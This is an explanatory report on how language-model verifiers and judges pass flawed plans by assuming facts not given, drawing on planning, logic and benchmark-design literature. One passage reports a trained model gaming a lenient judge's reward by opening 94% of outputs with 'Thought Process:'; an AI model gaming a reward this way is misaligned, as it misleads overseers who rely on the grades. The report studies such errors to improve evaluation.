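# Why language models pass flawed plans by assuming facts they were not given

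## What does it mean to pass a plan on facts nobody supplied?

Developers often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check work as well as to write. They give a model a problem and a proposed solution, often another model's, and ask whether the solution works. A model in this role is a *verifier*; papers also call it a judge or a critic. Verifiers sometimes reject sound solutions and sometimes pass flawed ones. In one kind of error, a plan contains a step that fails, but the verifier passes the plan because its reasoning relies on a convenient fact that appears nowhere in the material.

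In a constructed example, a clinic needs 300 doses of a vaccine by noon on Friday, and the doses must never get warmer than 8 °C. The plan is to pack them into cold boxes at a central store, leave at four on Thursday morning and drive 30 hours to the clinic. The boxes hold the temperature for 24 hours. A verifier gets these facts and has to decide whether the plan meets the clinic's needs. It answers yes, with the explanation that the boxes fall six hours short but "the driver can change the ice packs at a depot", although the facts it was given don't include a depot.

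The number of doses, the deadline and the temperature limit are the *stated goals*, the conditions in the prompt that the plan must meet. The drive is a *broken step* because, on the facts given, it delivers the doses on time but not cold. The depot is an *unsupported assumption*, a fact that the verdict depends on but that is neither in the prompt nor safe general knowledge, though it is hard to say where safe general knowledge ends. The depot involves several assumptions, since it can save the plan only if it is on the route, frozen packs are waiting there and the driver has orders to stop. The submitted plan doesn't include this stop, so the verifier has in effect approved a different plan.

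If a verifier assumes a depot exists and happens to be right, it has still told the clinic something it had no grounds for. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026), a study of arithmetic word problems and reading passages, likewise counts a premise as unsupported when the source lacks it, whether or not the premise is true.

If the boxes instead last 36 hours, the plan works with six hours to spare and the verifier should pass it. Failing it, say because vans sometimes break down, would be a *false rejection*, which means failing a plan that should pass. Passing the 24-hour version is a *false acceptance*. If the prompt does not include how long the boxes last, the right answer is an *undetermined verdict*, which means the given facts do not settle whether the plan meets its goals. A helpful verifier might add that the plan works if the boxes last at least 30 hours, which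 is a *conditional pass*.

None of the three versions mentions anyone loading the boxes into the van. This is a *missing step*, a step or premise that the conclusion needs and the text omits. It is harmless here because any reader can fill it in. The third version also omits the holding time, which a reader cannot work out from the rest of the text. Graders of mathematics have had to write this distinction down. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instructs GPT-5.4, as a proof checker, to give at most a small penalty for skipping a step that follows with little reasoning. It tells the checker to fail a proof that calls a step trivial when it is not, and to presume that the proof's author could not derive that step.

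Classical planning, the branch of computer science that treats plans as sequences of formally defined actions, has a stricter test. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes the standard tool, VAL, which takes a description of the domain, a problem and a list of actions. It checks that each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and that the final state meets the goal. If the plan is invalid, VAL also identifies the first action whose preconditions fail. It uses only the facts in its input, so if the problem file contains no depot, a plan that changes ice packs at one fails. Somebody must first put the whole situation into formal terms, including a holding time for the boxes, so VAL could not check the third version of the example as it stands.

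The usual formalism for language models is looser. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a verifier as a function V that takes a problem x and a solution y and returns 1 or 0, and an indicator c(x, y) that is 1 when y is a correct solution of x. A false acceptance is V = 1 with c = 0, and a false rejection is V = 0 with c = 1. The false acceptance rate is the share of *flawed* items that the verifier passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of *sound* items that it fails. Because V has only two outputs, whoever builds the test has to decide whether "not shown to work", as with the version without a holding time, counts as a fail. They also have to decide what c counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is an error if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if only the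 answer matters.

This report uses "false acceptance" for passing a flawed output and "false rejection" for failing a sound one, because papers disagree about which error to call a "false positive". Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies of verifier errors in the training of language models, use the term for rewarding an incorrect response, which is a false acceptance. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses it the same way, and such errors make up roughly 60–65% of the mistakes of its three best judges. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) run verifiers over the output of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools, and use "false positive" for a sound output that the verifier flagged, which is a false rejection. They cut false rejections by 99%, partly by making verifiers slower to fail outputs: an output fails only if every run in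 a panel of up to five fails it. They checked that deliberately severe failures were still caught, but the result does not offer a remedy for the vaccine verifier, whose error was a false acceptance.

### Where developers use verifiers

A model that fails a task once may well succeed on another try, so a common approach is to run it several times and have a verifier choose among the attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that does this. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 makes five attempts at each task, and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares them in pairs, rating each attempt on a 20-level scale. The system averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, whereas an ordinary judge would report only the most probable rating. It then averages the results over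 eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

A single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeds on 83.1% of the tasks. When the verifier chooses among five attempts, the success rate rises to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would reach 92.1%, the share of tasks on which at least one of the five attempts succeeds, so this one achieves a little over a third of the possible gain. In a separate test on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, its best accuracy was 78.3%, so it chose the failed attempt in about one pair in five. Choosing the best plan is also an easier task than deciding whether a plan should pass, because a verifier that only chooses will still return one of five vaccine delivery plans when all five let the vaccine get warm.

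Verifiers also grade agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools. The verifier reads the record of what the agent did and decides whether the agent did the job. These records are long. The coding records in RuVerBench, a benchmark of such grading from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), average 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the baseline judge works from screenshots, actions, lists of screen elements and the agent's own reasoning, and is told "Do not assume information beyond what is provided." This instruction tells the judge not to invent facts, but it may not prevent this.

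In training, the verifier's verdict becomes a reward. The model produces several answers to a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the training procedure makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi note that a popular version of this procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false acceptances. In one experiment they survey, the judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock phrases of reasoning, and by the end of training 94.26% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". A planner trained with the vaccine verifier would get the same reward for choosing a 24-hour box as for choosing a 36-hour one.

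Review before action is the use closest to the vaccine example. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, can hand its plan to a second model from a different family before it writes any code. The reviewer, Rubber Duck, is meant to list missed details, edge cases and "assumptions worth questioning". According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, it sorts its findings by severity, and the agent must fix any "blocking" issue for the work to succeed. At first GPT reviewed Claude, and GitHub (2026) later extended the arrangement so that Claude also reviews GPT.

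One of GitHub's examples of a broken step is a proposed scheduler that would have started and exited at once without running any jobs. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming problems from public code repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. That figure is based on solved problems and doesn't measure how many broken plans the reviewer let through. Rubber Duck's read-only access to the code matters a good deal for invented facts, because it can check whether a function that a plan relies on exists, whereas the vaccine verifier had only the prompt.

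### Four ways a bad plan can pass

The word "pass" on its own reveals little about what went wrong. Suppose four verifiers all approve the 24-hour version of the vaccine plan. One checks the number of doses and the arrival time and never sets the 24 hours against the 30; the flaw goes unnoticed. Another writes that the boxes run out early and then produces the depot, which is an invented repair. A third reads the goal loosely, and takes "never warmer than 8 °C" to mean cold for most of the trip. The last passes nearly everything put in front of it, and would have approved delivery by bicycle. Only the invented repair is, strictly speaking, passing a plan on facts nobody supplied. ("Notice" is shorthand here for what the verifier's written explanation mentions.)

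Blanket approval is the easiest of these to spot, given enough flawed items. When Madiraju asked four models whether worked solutions followed, one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered only VALID for 148 of 150 items. That doesn't seem to be reasoning from an invented premise. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a milder form in 14 models that judged feedback on school students' Python programs. Most recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. Overall accuracy hides this failure because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that passed every item would have scored around 92.5%.

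Peng and colleagues give a good example of loose reading. A user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent has hidden instructions never to reveal such keys and never to mention the rule. It refuses, and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. A judge must then check whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answers yes because the agent revealed no secrets. It makes up no facts about the case, but it answers an easier question than the one it was given. Peng and colleagues call a related habit "partial satisfaction", where a judge treats fragments of evidence as complete fulfilment. They also found that some judges add requirements nobody wrote, so verifiers are not lenient by nature.

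It is hard to tell whether a verifier missed a flaw or patched it by supplying the missing fact itself, because the verdict is the same either way. In one proof in *LogicGraph* (2026), a step needs a rule that the proof never cites. A formal checker rejects the step, but the language-model judges mark it valid. They may have restored the rule from the context or from their own background knowledge, as the paper suggests, or they may not have looked for one.

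*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) is one of the few attempts to separate flaws a model excuses from flaws it misses, though it tested definitions rather than plans. The researchers removed a phrase or swapped key words in entries from an international standard, then asked models whether the results were correct. They read the explanations behind 50 false acceptances from each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, 62% of the explanations engaged with the flaw and excused it, while 38% showed no awareness of it. For the other five models (counting GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning separately), the excused share ranged from 20% to 44%. Those five mostly made the opposite error, rejecting between 62% and 84% of the correct definitions.

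That is useful evidence, but it does not count invented repairs, because a model can also excuse a gap by deciding that it does not matter, which is closer to loose reading. In an example from Kwok and colleagues, the verifier's reasoning identified what was wrong with a failed attempt and then described the other attempt as only "slightly cleaner"; a conventional judge on a five-point scale scored the two as equal in 88 of 100 runs. The evidence is also limited because vendors hide or summarise their models' internal reasoning, so Ejaz and colleagues had to work from the explanation in the final answer, which may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

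Still, some explanations show the repair plainly. The standard defines *standby redundancy* as the use of redundant elements left inoperative "until a failure occurs in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues deleted the last four words. GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, accepted the shortened definition, and its explanation described the standby element as taking over when the *primary* element fails. It had restored the missing phrase and then graded the text as if the phrase had been there. This complicates any simple rule against such repairs, because the restored phrase was correct. Background knowledge was enough to complete the definition, but it could not have established that there was a depot on the road to the clinic.

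## Which unstated assumptions may a verifier make?

A verifier that assumed nothing would have to fail the vaccine plan even with 36-hour boxes. The delivery also needs fuel in the van, an open road and a driver who turns up, and the prompt mentions none of these. Adding them to the prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because they depend on further unstated facts, such as a working fuel pump.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this the *qualification problem*. In his example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible, and anyone can always think of another condition to add.

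McCarthy also discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. Told that the puzzle has no bridge, the solver replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge", and then proposes a helicopter. When he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. A verifier that reasoned like this solver would pass the flawed bridge plan and fail the proper solution. Banning every unstated assumption would rule out the bridge, but it would also rule out the proper solution, which needs oars that the puzzle doesn't mention.

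McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, is a rule for guessing. It assumes that the only things with a given property are the ones that the known facts force to have it. If A(P) is a sentence that contains what is known about a property P, the rule adds, for any property Φ that one can write down:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if a narrower property Φ would fit everything known about P, then P covers nothing beyond Φ. Applying this rule to the objects in the puzzle rules out the bridge. McCarthy keeps the oars by adding the common knowledge that a boat will get people across a river unless something prevents it. He then applies the rule to the things that prevent it. If the facts don't imply a leak, the solver may conclude that there isn't one.

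The same rule applies to the vaccine plan. With 24-hour boxes and a 30-hour drive, the facts imply an obstacle, and the rule can't remove it. With 36-hour boxes, the facts imply no obstacle, so the plan passes. It would no longer pass if the verifier learned that the road was flooded. McCarthy calls this reasoning *non-monotonic* because a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

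The version without a holding time is harder. McCarthy discusses a similar case in which a program moves toy blocks, and a block might be too heavy to move. If the block's weight isn't given, the program can guess that it is light enough, on the assumption that the facts provided would have included any problem with its weight. But someone has to decide whether to allow this further guess, and McCarthy leaves such decisions to rules of thumb for each domain. For a box of vaccine, guessing that the holding time is long enough looks reckless, because a planner who never checked it would have written the same prompt.

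### Closed and open worlds

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) addresses a simpler form of this question for databases by distinguishing two policies. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything that cannot be proved from the data counts as false. An airline's database lists every flight, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, that flight does not fly that route. Under the *open-world assumption*, the missing entry leaves the matter unknown. Reiter also describes a database of four teachers that records two of them as teaching a certain student. A query for the teachers who do *not* teach that student returns the other two under the closed-world assumption, but returns nobody under the open-world assumption because no record rules anyone out.

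Reiter stresses that the closed-world assumption is safe only if whoever built the database knew everything about its subject. That condition is reasonable to assume for an airline's database of its own flights, but much less reasonable for a paragraph about a vaccine delivery.

If a problem doesn't mention a depot on the road to the clinic, a verifier making the closed-world assumption concludes that there is none, while one making the open-world assumption leaves open whether there is one. Under either assumption, the verifier cannot treat the depot as real or add a stop that the plan lacks.

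The missing holding time leads to a contradiction in a closed world. The boxes either last 30 hours or run out sooner, but neither can be proved from the prompt, so a closed world makes both false. Reiter gives this case in symbols, as a database that contains only "Pa or Pb". The designer could avoid the contradiction by representing only one of the two properties, but that choice would decide the verdict. If the property is "lasts 30 hours", the closed world makes it false and the plan fails. If it is "runs out early", the closed world makes that false and the plan passes. An open world correctly leaves the verdict undetermined.

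Neither policy works for fuel. When fuel isn't mentioned, a closed-world verifier assumes the tank is empty and an open-world verifier treats the fuel level as unknown, so neither would pass the sound plan. A verifier therefore can't apply one policy to everything. It needs to use McCarthy's default, which assumes that things are in ordinary working order unless told otherwise, but treat any quantity the plan depends on as unknown until it is given.

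### Why good listeners make poor checkers

In conversation, people fill gaps like these without noticing. David Lewis called this *accommodation* in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If a remark is acceptable only given some further fact, listeners start to take that fact for granted unless someone objects. For example, after hearing "All Fred's children are asleep", they assume for the rest of the conversation that Fred has children.

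In one of Lewis's examples, two people are plotting to steal plutonium, and one tells the other to drive the getaway car up to the side gate. Nobody had mentioned a car, but the plan now includes one, unless the other plotter would prefer a different vehicle. Lewis points out that the plotters *plan* for the car but more likely *presuppose* the gate. The difference matters for checking because plotters can add a car by agreeing to bring one, but they can't put a gate in a fence by agreeing that it is there. The vaccine verifier accommodated both a stop, which the planner could have added but didn't, and a depot, which had to exist already.

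Lewis contrasts accommodation with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls, but setting off after three does not make it four. Verification should be more like baseball. Accommodation does little damage among people who know the facts and can object, but objecting is the verifier's job, and if it accommodates instead, there may be nobody else to object.

Philosophers also recommend a deliberate form of the habit, the *principle of charity*, by which readers choose the interpretation that makes the most sense of what someone said. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier separates a moderate version from a strong one. Under moderate charity, the reader takes the more plausible of two readings only when the wording and context fit both equally well. Under strong charity, the reader may also alter or add premises until the argument is as good as it can be. Govier objects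 that this shows only whether the conclusion is true given some other set of premises.

A verifier can safely use moderate charity, for instance to take "noon on Friday" as noon at the clinic. Strong charity is what gets the 24-hour plan passed. (Whether models pick up the habit from human writing is a separate question.)

### Four kinds of assumption, and a test

*General regularities* are the safest things to assume, for example that ice melts or that a drive does not change the number of doses in the van. *Normal conditions*, such as a full tank or a passable road, usually hold but can fail, so a verifier may assume them unless something in the prompt suggests otherwise. A verifier may not add *specific favourable facts* that happen to make the plan work, as the depot does. It also may not assume *facts that contradict the prompt*, for example that 24-hour boxes really last 30 hours because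 manufacturers are cautious. It can report that it doubts a figure, but it must still use that figure to reach its verdict.

Three questions help to sort unstated assumptions. Would the verdict change if the assumption were false? Is the assumption common knowledge? Could it easily be false?

Two of these questions closely resemble ones in Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which describes a method, first developed for military use, for finding the weak points in a finished plan. Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it and "vulnerable" if events could overturn it, and tells planners to look for assumptions that are both. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a Fatal Oversight* gives two examples from Iraq. Planners wrongly assumed that a force of Iraqi expatriates would help to provide security, but the error hardly mattered because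 the force had fewer than 1,000 members. They also assumed that Iraqi police and officials would stay at their posts. If that assumption was wrong, the coalition would have hundreds of thousands of jobs to fill.

The question about common knowledge is needed because a verifier that has only the prompt cannot phone to ask about a depot, as a human planner could, and must rely on what it has grounds to believe. The 36-hour plan fails without fuel, and the 24-hour plan fails without the depot. But everyone knows that people fill the tank before a long drive, so an empty tank would be surprising. Nobody could know from the prompt that there is a depot, and it would be normal for the road not to have one.

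The driver is a harder case. Nobody can safely drive for 30 hours without sleep. If the 30 hours already allow for rest or a second driver, the van arrives at ten on Friday morning. If they are hours at the wheel and a lone driver stops to sleep for eight, it arrives at six in the evening, which is six hours late and two hours after even the 36-hour boxes run out. So the verdict depends on whether the verifier assumes that the 30 hours include rest. The test gives reasons both for and against assuming this, because long journeys are commonly known to need rest and people who give a journey time have usually allowed for it, but planners can also forget it. A plain pass is defensible, because the plan gives 30 hours as the time to reach the clinic, though a careful verifier would mention the driver.

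The 36-hour figure raises a different difficulty, because whether a fact is common knowledge depends on who is reading. How long a cold box lasts depends on the heat outside. A pharmacist would probably ask what temperature the figure assumes, but most other readers would not. A model trained on pharmacy manuals and many other kinds of text belongs to no obvious group of readers. Even trained annotators who have the whole text of a contract disagree about what it supports.

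Sometimes the first question has no clear answer either, because the goal is ambiguous and the test can't settle what it means. For example, the verdict does not depend on the clinic having a refrigerator if the 8 °C limit ends at delivery, but it may well if the limit lasts until a nurse has given the final dose.

### If strictness would fail every plan

The strongest objection is that a strict reader would reject every real plan. Dewar estimates that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unstated. Even stating them all would not satisfy a sufficiently strict reader. Lewis Carroll showed this with a tortoise who accepts A, B, and that if A and B are true then Z is true, but won't accept Z until someone adds a premise saying that Z follows from these. Govier explains in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that the longer argument then needs a longer premise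 of the same sort, and so on without end. At some point a reader has to use a rule that is not written into the argument.

Strict readers also tend to win arguments they shouldn't. Lewis observed that the standards in a conversation rise more easily than they fall, and that raising them seems commendable even when it gets in the way of what people are trying to do. He saw no reason to think that a sceptic is right just because he gets the last word. A verifier that fails the 36-hour plan because vans sometimes break down has found nothing wrong with the plan, though it may look rigorous.

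The objection is a good one against any verifier that can only pass or fail a plan. A verifier that can also give a conditional pass can approve the version without a holding time, provided someone checks the boxes before packing them. McCarthy took a similar view of everyday plans. He wrote that the absence of a bridge is a convention in a puzzle, but a person at a real riverbank would treat it as a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan.

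Marine Corps University's *Assumptions* teaches military planners to record their assumptions and track each one until somebody confirms or disproves it. Where possible, planners also send the assumptions up to headquarters, so that the senior commander knows what risk a subordinate is accepting. Operation plans may contain assumptions but operation orders may not, because during execution an assumption becomes a risk. Similarly, a conditional pass on the vaccine plan is useful on Wednesday, while there is still time to check the boxes. If the van leaves on Thursday and nobody has checked them, the clinic runs the same risk as if the verifier had passed the plan unconditionally.

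A conditional pass is an evasion when the condition only repeats the plan's goal, as in "The plan works if the vaccine stays cold". Similarly, any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". Govier would ban that premise because it is exactly as hard to assess as the original argument. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem*, points out that adding such a premise can make a valid argument even out of "Roses are red" and "Violets are blue".

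Other conditions are specific enough, but the prompt or the plan already rules them out. "It works if the boxes last 30 hours" is a good verdict when nobody knows how long the boxes last, but not when the prompt gives 24 hours. "It works if the driver changes the ice packs at a depot" depends on a stop that the plan does not include, so the honest verdict is that the plan fails, with the stop as a suggested revision.

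A verifier could also avoid being wrong by making every verdict conditional on fuel, weather and traffic. American joint military doctrine requires an assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue" (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*), and the requirement that it be essential would exclude most of those conditions. If the verifier attaches the same conditions to the 24-hour plan, the 36-hour plan and the plan with no holding time, it has not distinguished between them, and the clinic still has to check them itself.

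## How can the failure be measured?

A verifier that passes the 24-hour vaccine plan may have assumed a depot it was not told about, or it may pass every plan. Because one verdict is not enough to tell which, it can help to compare verdicts on several versions of the same plan. Researchers therefore build tests from *matched pairs*, items that differ only in the one fact or step that determines the correct verdict.

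### Building an item

The designer starts from a sound plan. The 36-hour version is nearly good enough, but the prompt should say "30 hours, including rest stops" so that the verdict doesn't depend on when the driver sleeps. When Yang and Wang (2026) built 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, they likewise discarded any problem whose answer would change noticeably under another reasonable reading. They also kept each problem at least 5% away from the point where its classification would change. In the vaccine example, that margin would rule out boxes that last 30 hours and ten minutes.

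Next, the designer changes one fact so that a step no longer works, here from 36 hours to 24, and keeps the rest of the wording the same. In one of Yang and Wang's pairs, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down, so its left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The sound version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the reading in the flawed version is 2.84 mm downward, which is impossible under the stated loads.

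The designer then has to confirm that the flaw makes the plan fail and that nothing in the text repairs it. If the prompt mentions that the van is refrigerated, 24-hour boxes do no harm and the label is wrong. General knowledge can also make a plan work. CORE, a benchmark of everyday decisions, dropped one scenario that relied on a jewellery store not replacing watch batteries, because many do, and another because household bleach can chlorinate a pool.

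A third version omits the deciding fact, here the holding time, so the correct verdict is "undetermined". A verifier that handles the other two versions well may still assume a convenient figure. Deleting a fact is a cleaner test than deleting a step because, as Madiraju points out, readers can often infer a missing step. Adding a harmless edit, such as changing 36 hours to 40, tests whether the verifier reacts to any change at all.

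Finally, the designer asks the verifier for a verdict and reasons on each version, using a separate conversation for each, and repeats the whole test. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of Yang and Wang's 30 flawed problems in three runs. In a fourth run about a day later, with the same prompts, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its answers vary that much.

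The answers a model is allowed to give also affect how often it rejects flawed material. Yang and Wang's models were solving problems rather than checking plans, and at first could report only "solved" or "cannot solve". When the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect, Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to 30. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 9 to 30, but it solved only 19 of the sound versions, down from 24. A test of plans should offer "undetermined" from the start and report those answers separately. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), which checks plans with a formal tool, reports its "unknown" results separately because counting them as valid can inflate accuracy.

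### Where the correct labels come from

The easiest way to know that a plan is flawed is to plant the flaw deliberately. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) show how much checking this takes. Their five datasets pair long solutions with notes on their errors, and cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. For one dataset, they had GPT-4 plant errors in worked solutions to mathematics and science problems, then reviewed every result by hand and kept 95 of 187 questions. Even then, four of the corrupted solutions happened to reach the right answer.

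For the programming problems, Recchia and colleagues asked GPT-4 to insert a subtle bug and kept only the programs that then failed the original test cases. This is safer than assuming that the edit broke the program, but few plans come with test cases. They acknowledge that planted flaws may also differ from the ones models produce on their own.

A solver can supply the label if the problem has a formal description. Yang and Wang required two independent numerical methods to agree to one part in a million on every answer, and used a third program to confirm the planted flaws in three of their five families of problems. Such labels depend on an accurate translation into formal terms. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues had two reviewers check 275 items from FOLIO, a dataset of short stories and conclusions with translations into logic. They found incorrect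 translations in 42.5% of the items. FOLIO's own labels differed from a solver's in 18% of cases, mostly because of bad formulas. In 2%, the conclusion followed only with unstated background knowledge, and it was unclear whether a reader could assume it.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) traced why 39 human-written steps did not follow from their premises, according to a solver, once both were translated into logical form. Only 21 of the failures came from errors of reasoning, while 11 came from the translation and 7 from mistakes in the dataset. Counting every step the solver rejected as a reasoning error would therefore have nearly doubled the number of errors attributed to the human writers.

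Experts can judge plans that nobody can formalise, but they disagree. In the medical part of FindTheFlaws, two clinicians answered each of 319 difficult questions, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. On 97 questions, neither gave the official answer. The clinicians or the answer key might have been wrong, or British and American practice might differ, so Recchia and colleagues excluded those questions. In the researchers' arguments about surgery, reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383 sentences. Excluding disputed items makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier.

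A person can also settle disagreements over labels. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate among language models, and its lead author resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed what. The lead author decided 42 of the 237 labels this way, but the share was much higher among solutions with a correct answer and a reasoning error, the kind most like a plan that passes on an invented fact. There were only 24 of these, and the lead author decided the label for 16.

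### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose verifiers A and B each judge 100 sound plans and 100 broken ones. A passes 95 of the sound plans and 40 of the broken ones. B passes 75 of the sound plans and 12 of the broken ones.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 5% | 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 12% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| Share of passed plans that are sound, if 20% of submissions are | 0.37 | 0.61 |
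| The same, if 80% of submissions are | 0.90 | 0.96 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of sound plans passed and the share of broken plans failed. For A this is (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775, and for B (0.75 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.815.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing judges because it doesn't depend on the proportion of violations in the test. In one of its examples, 8.3% of the responses break a rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the acceptable responses, while the other catches 57% and passes 92%. The second judge has higher ordinary accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because acceptable responses are so common, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

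Whoever receives a "pass" wants to know something else, namely how likely the plan is to be sound. That depends on what people submit. If π is the share of submitted plans that are sound, s the share of sound plans the verifier passes and f its false acceptance rate, then the share of passed plans that are sound is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

When 20% of submissions are sound, A's figure is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.32), or about 0.37, so most of the plans A passes are broken. When 80% are sound, it is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.08), or about 0.90, though A hasn't changed. *ARE* (2025) reports a similar figure from testing verifiers on 450 hand-labelled records of agents at work. When the verifier was a language model alone (Llama 3.3 70B), only 53% of the runs it passed had succeeded.

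B scores better on every row of the table except false rejections, but that row can matter most. Out of 1,000 plans of which 800 are sound, A passes 80 broken plans and rejects 40 sound ones, while B passes 24 and rejects 200. B therefore stops 56 more broken plans but rejects 160 more sound ones, which is worthwhile only if passing a broken plan does at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, a difference that balanced accuracy ignores. If only 200 of the 1,000 plans are sound, B stops 224 more broken plans and rejects only 40 more sound ones.

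The *paired score* gives credit only when the verifier gets both members of a matched pair right. A verifier that passes every plan and one that flips a coin both have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but the first gets no pairs right and the second gets about a quarter. The paired score can't be calculated from the rates in the table, because it also depends on whether the errors fall on the same pairs. If the 200 plans are 100 matched pairs, A must get between 55 and 60 pairs right, and B between 63 and 75.

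Scoring this way shows when a model rejects a problem without checking it. In Yang and Wang's test, the small open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 sound ones, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculation was hard to do by hand.

### Telling an invented fact from a missed flaw

A verifier can get a good paired score without finding the right flaw. Recchia and colleagues asked models from early 2025 both whether a solution was flawed and what was wrong with it. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at the first task but clearly worse at the second. A stricter test gives credit for a rejection only if the stated reason names the planted flaw. This test is noisier than scoring verdicts, because even experts describe the same error differently. When an explanation was right about whether a program worked but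 wrong about why, one expert's description of the mistake matched the reference only 26% of the time.

When a verifier wrongly accepts a plan, the tester can look for invented facts by asking it to list every fact its verdict relies on, then checking each one against the prompt. For *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), Hu, Ahir and colleagues had two security experts read free-form explanations by four models that were looking for memory errors in code. Between 19% and 34% of the responses, depending on the model, relied on claims that the supplied code could not confirm. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, declared one function safe because callers always pass it valid data, which it called "an accepted kernel convention". Hu and colleagues propose a structured record that, like the tester's list, separates out such assumptions so that a checker can find them. *Theoria* (2026) is stricter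 and requires a proof to add and justify each premise in a separate step before using it.

The tester can ignore normal conditions on the list, such as a full tank. The depot is suspect, so the tester adds "There is no depot on the route" to the prompt. If the verifier now rejects the 24-hour plan, its earlier pass probably depended on assuming a depot.

But the new sentence might also have prompted the verifier to recheck the ice packs and find a flaw it had missed. As one control, the tester can add a sentence of similar length that mentions the packs but doesn't settle whether the plan works. This should not change the verdict. As a second control, the tester can add the depot sentence to the 36-hour plan, which doesn't need a depot and should still pass. If the verifier now rejects that plan, it may just be responding to the sentence's negative wording.

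If the verifier missed the flaw altogether on the first run, the tester may have no suspect fact to deny. The tester can instead state the flaw outright, by adding that the boxes will run out six hours before the van arrives. If the verifier then rejects the plan, it probably hadn't compared the two times before. If it still passes the plan, it is excusing or repairing the flaw.

Each version needs many runs, since a single changed verdict may be chance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. In their main example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's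 inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30.

They treat these measured changes as evidence, but not the explanations that go with them, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. The same caution applies to a verifier's list of facts, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In experiments that plant a hint in the prompt, reasoning models reported using the hint in only 1–20% of cases, according to earlier work cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if altering it changes either the position the model then argues for or its answer.

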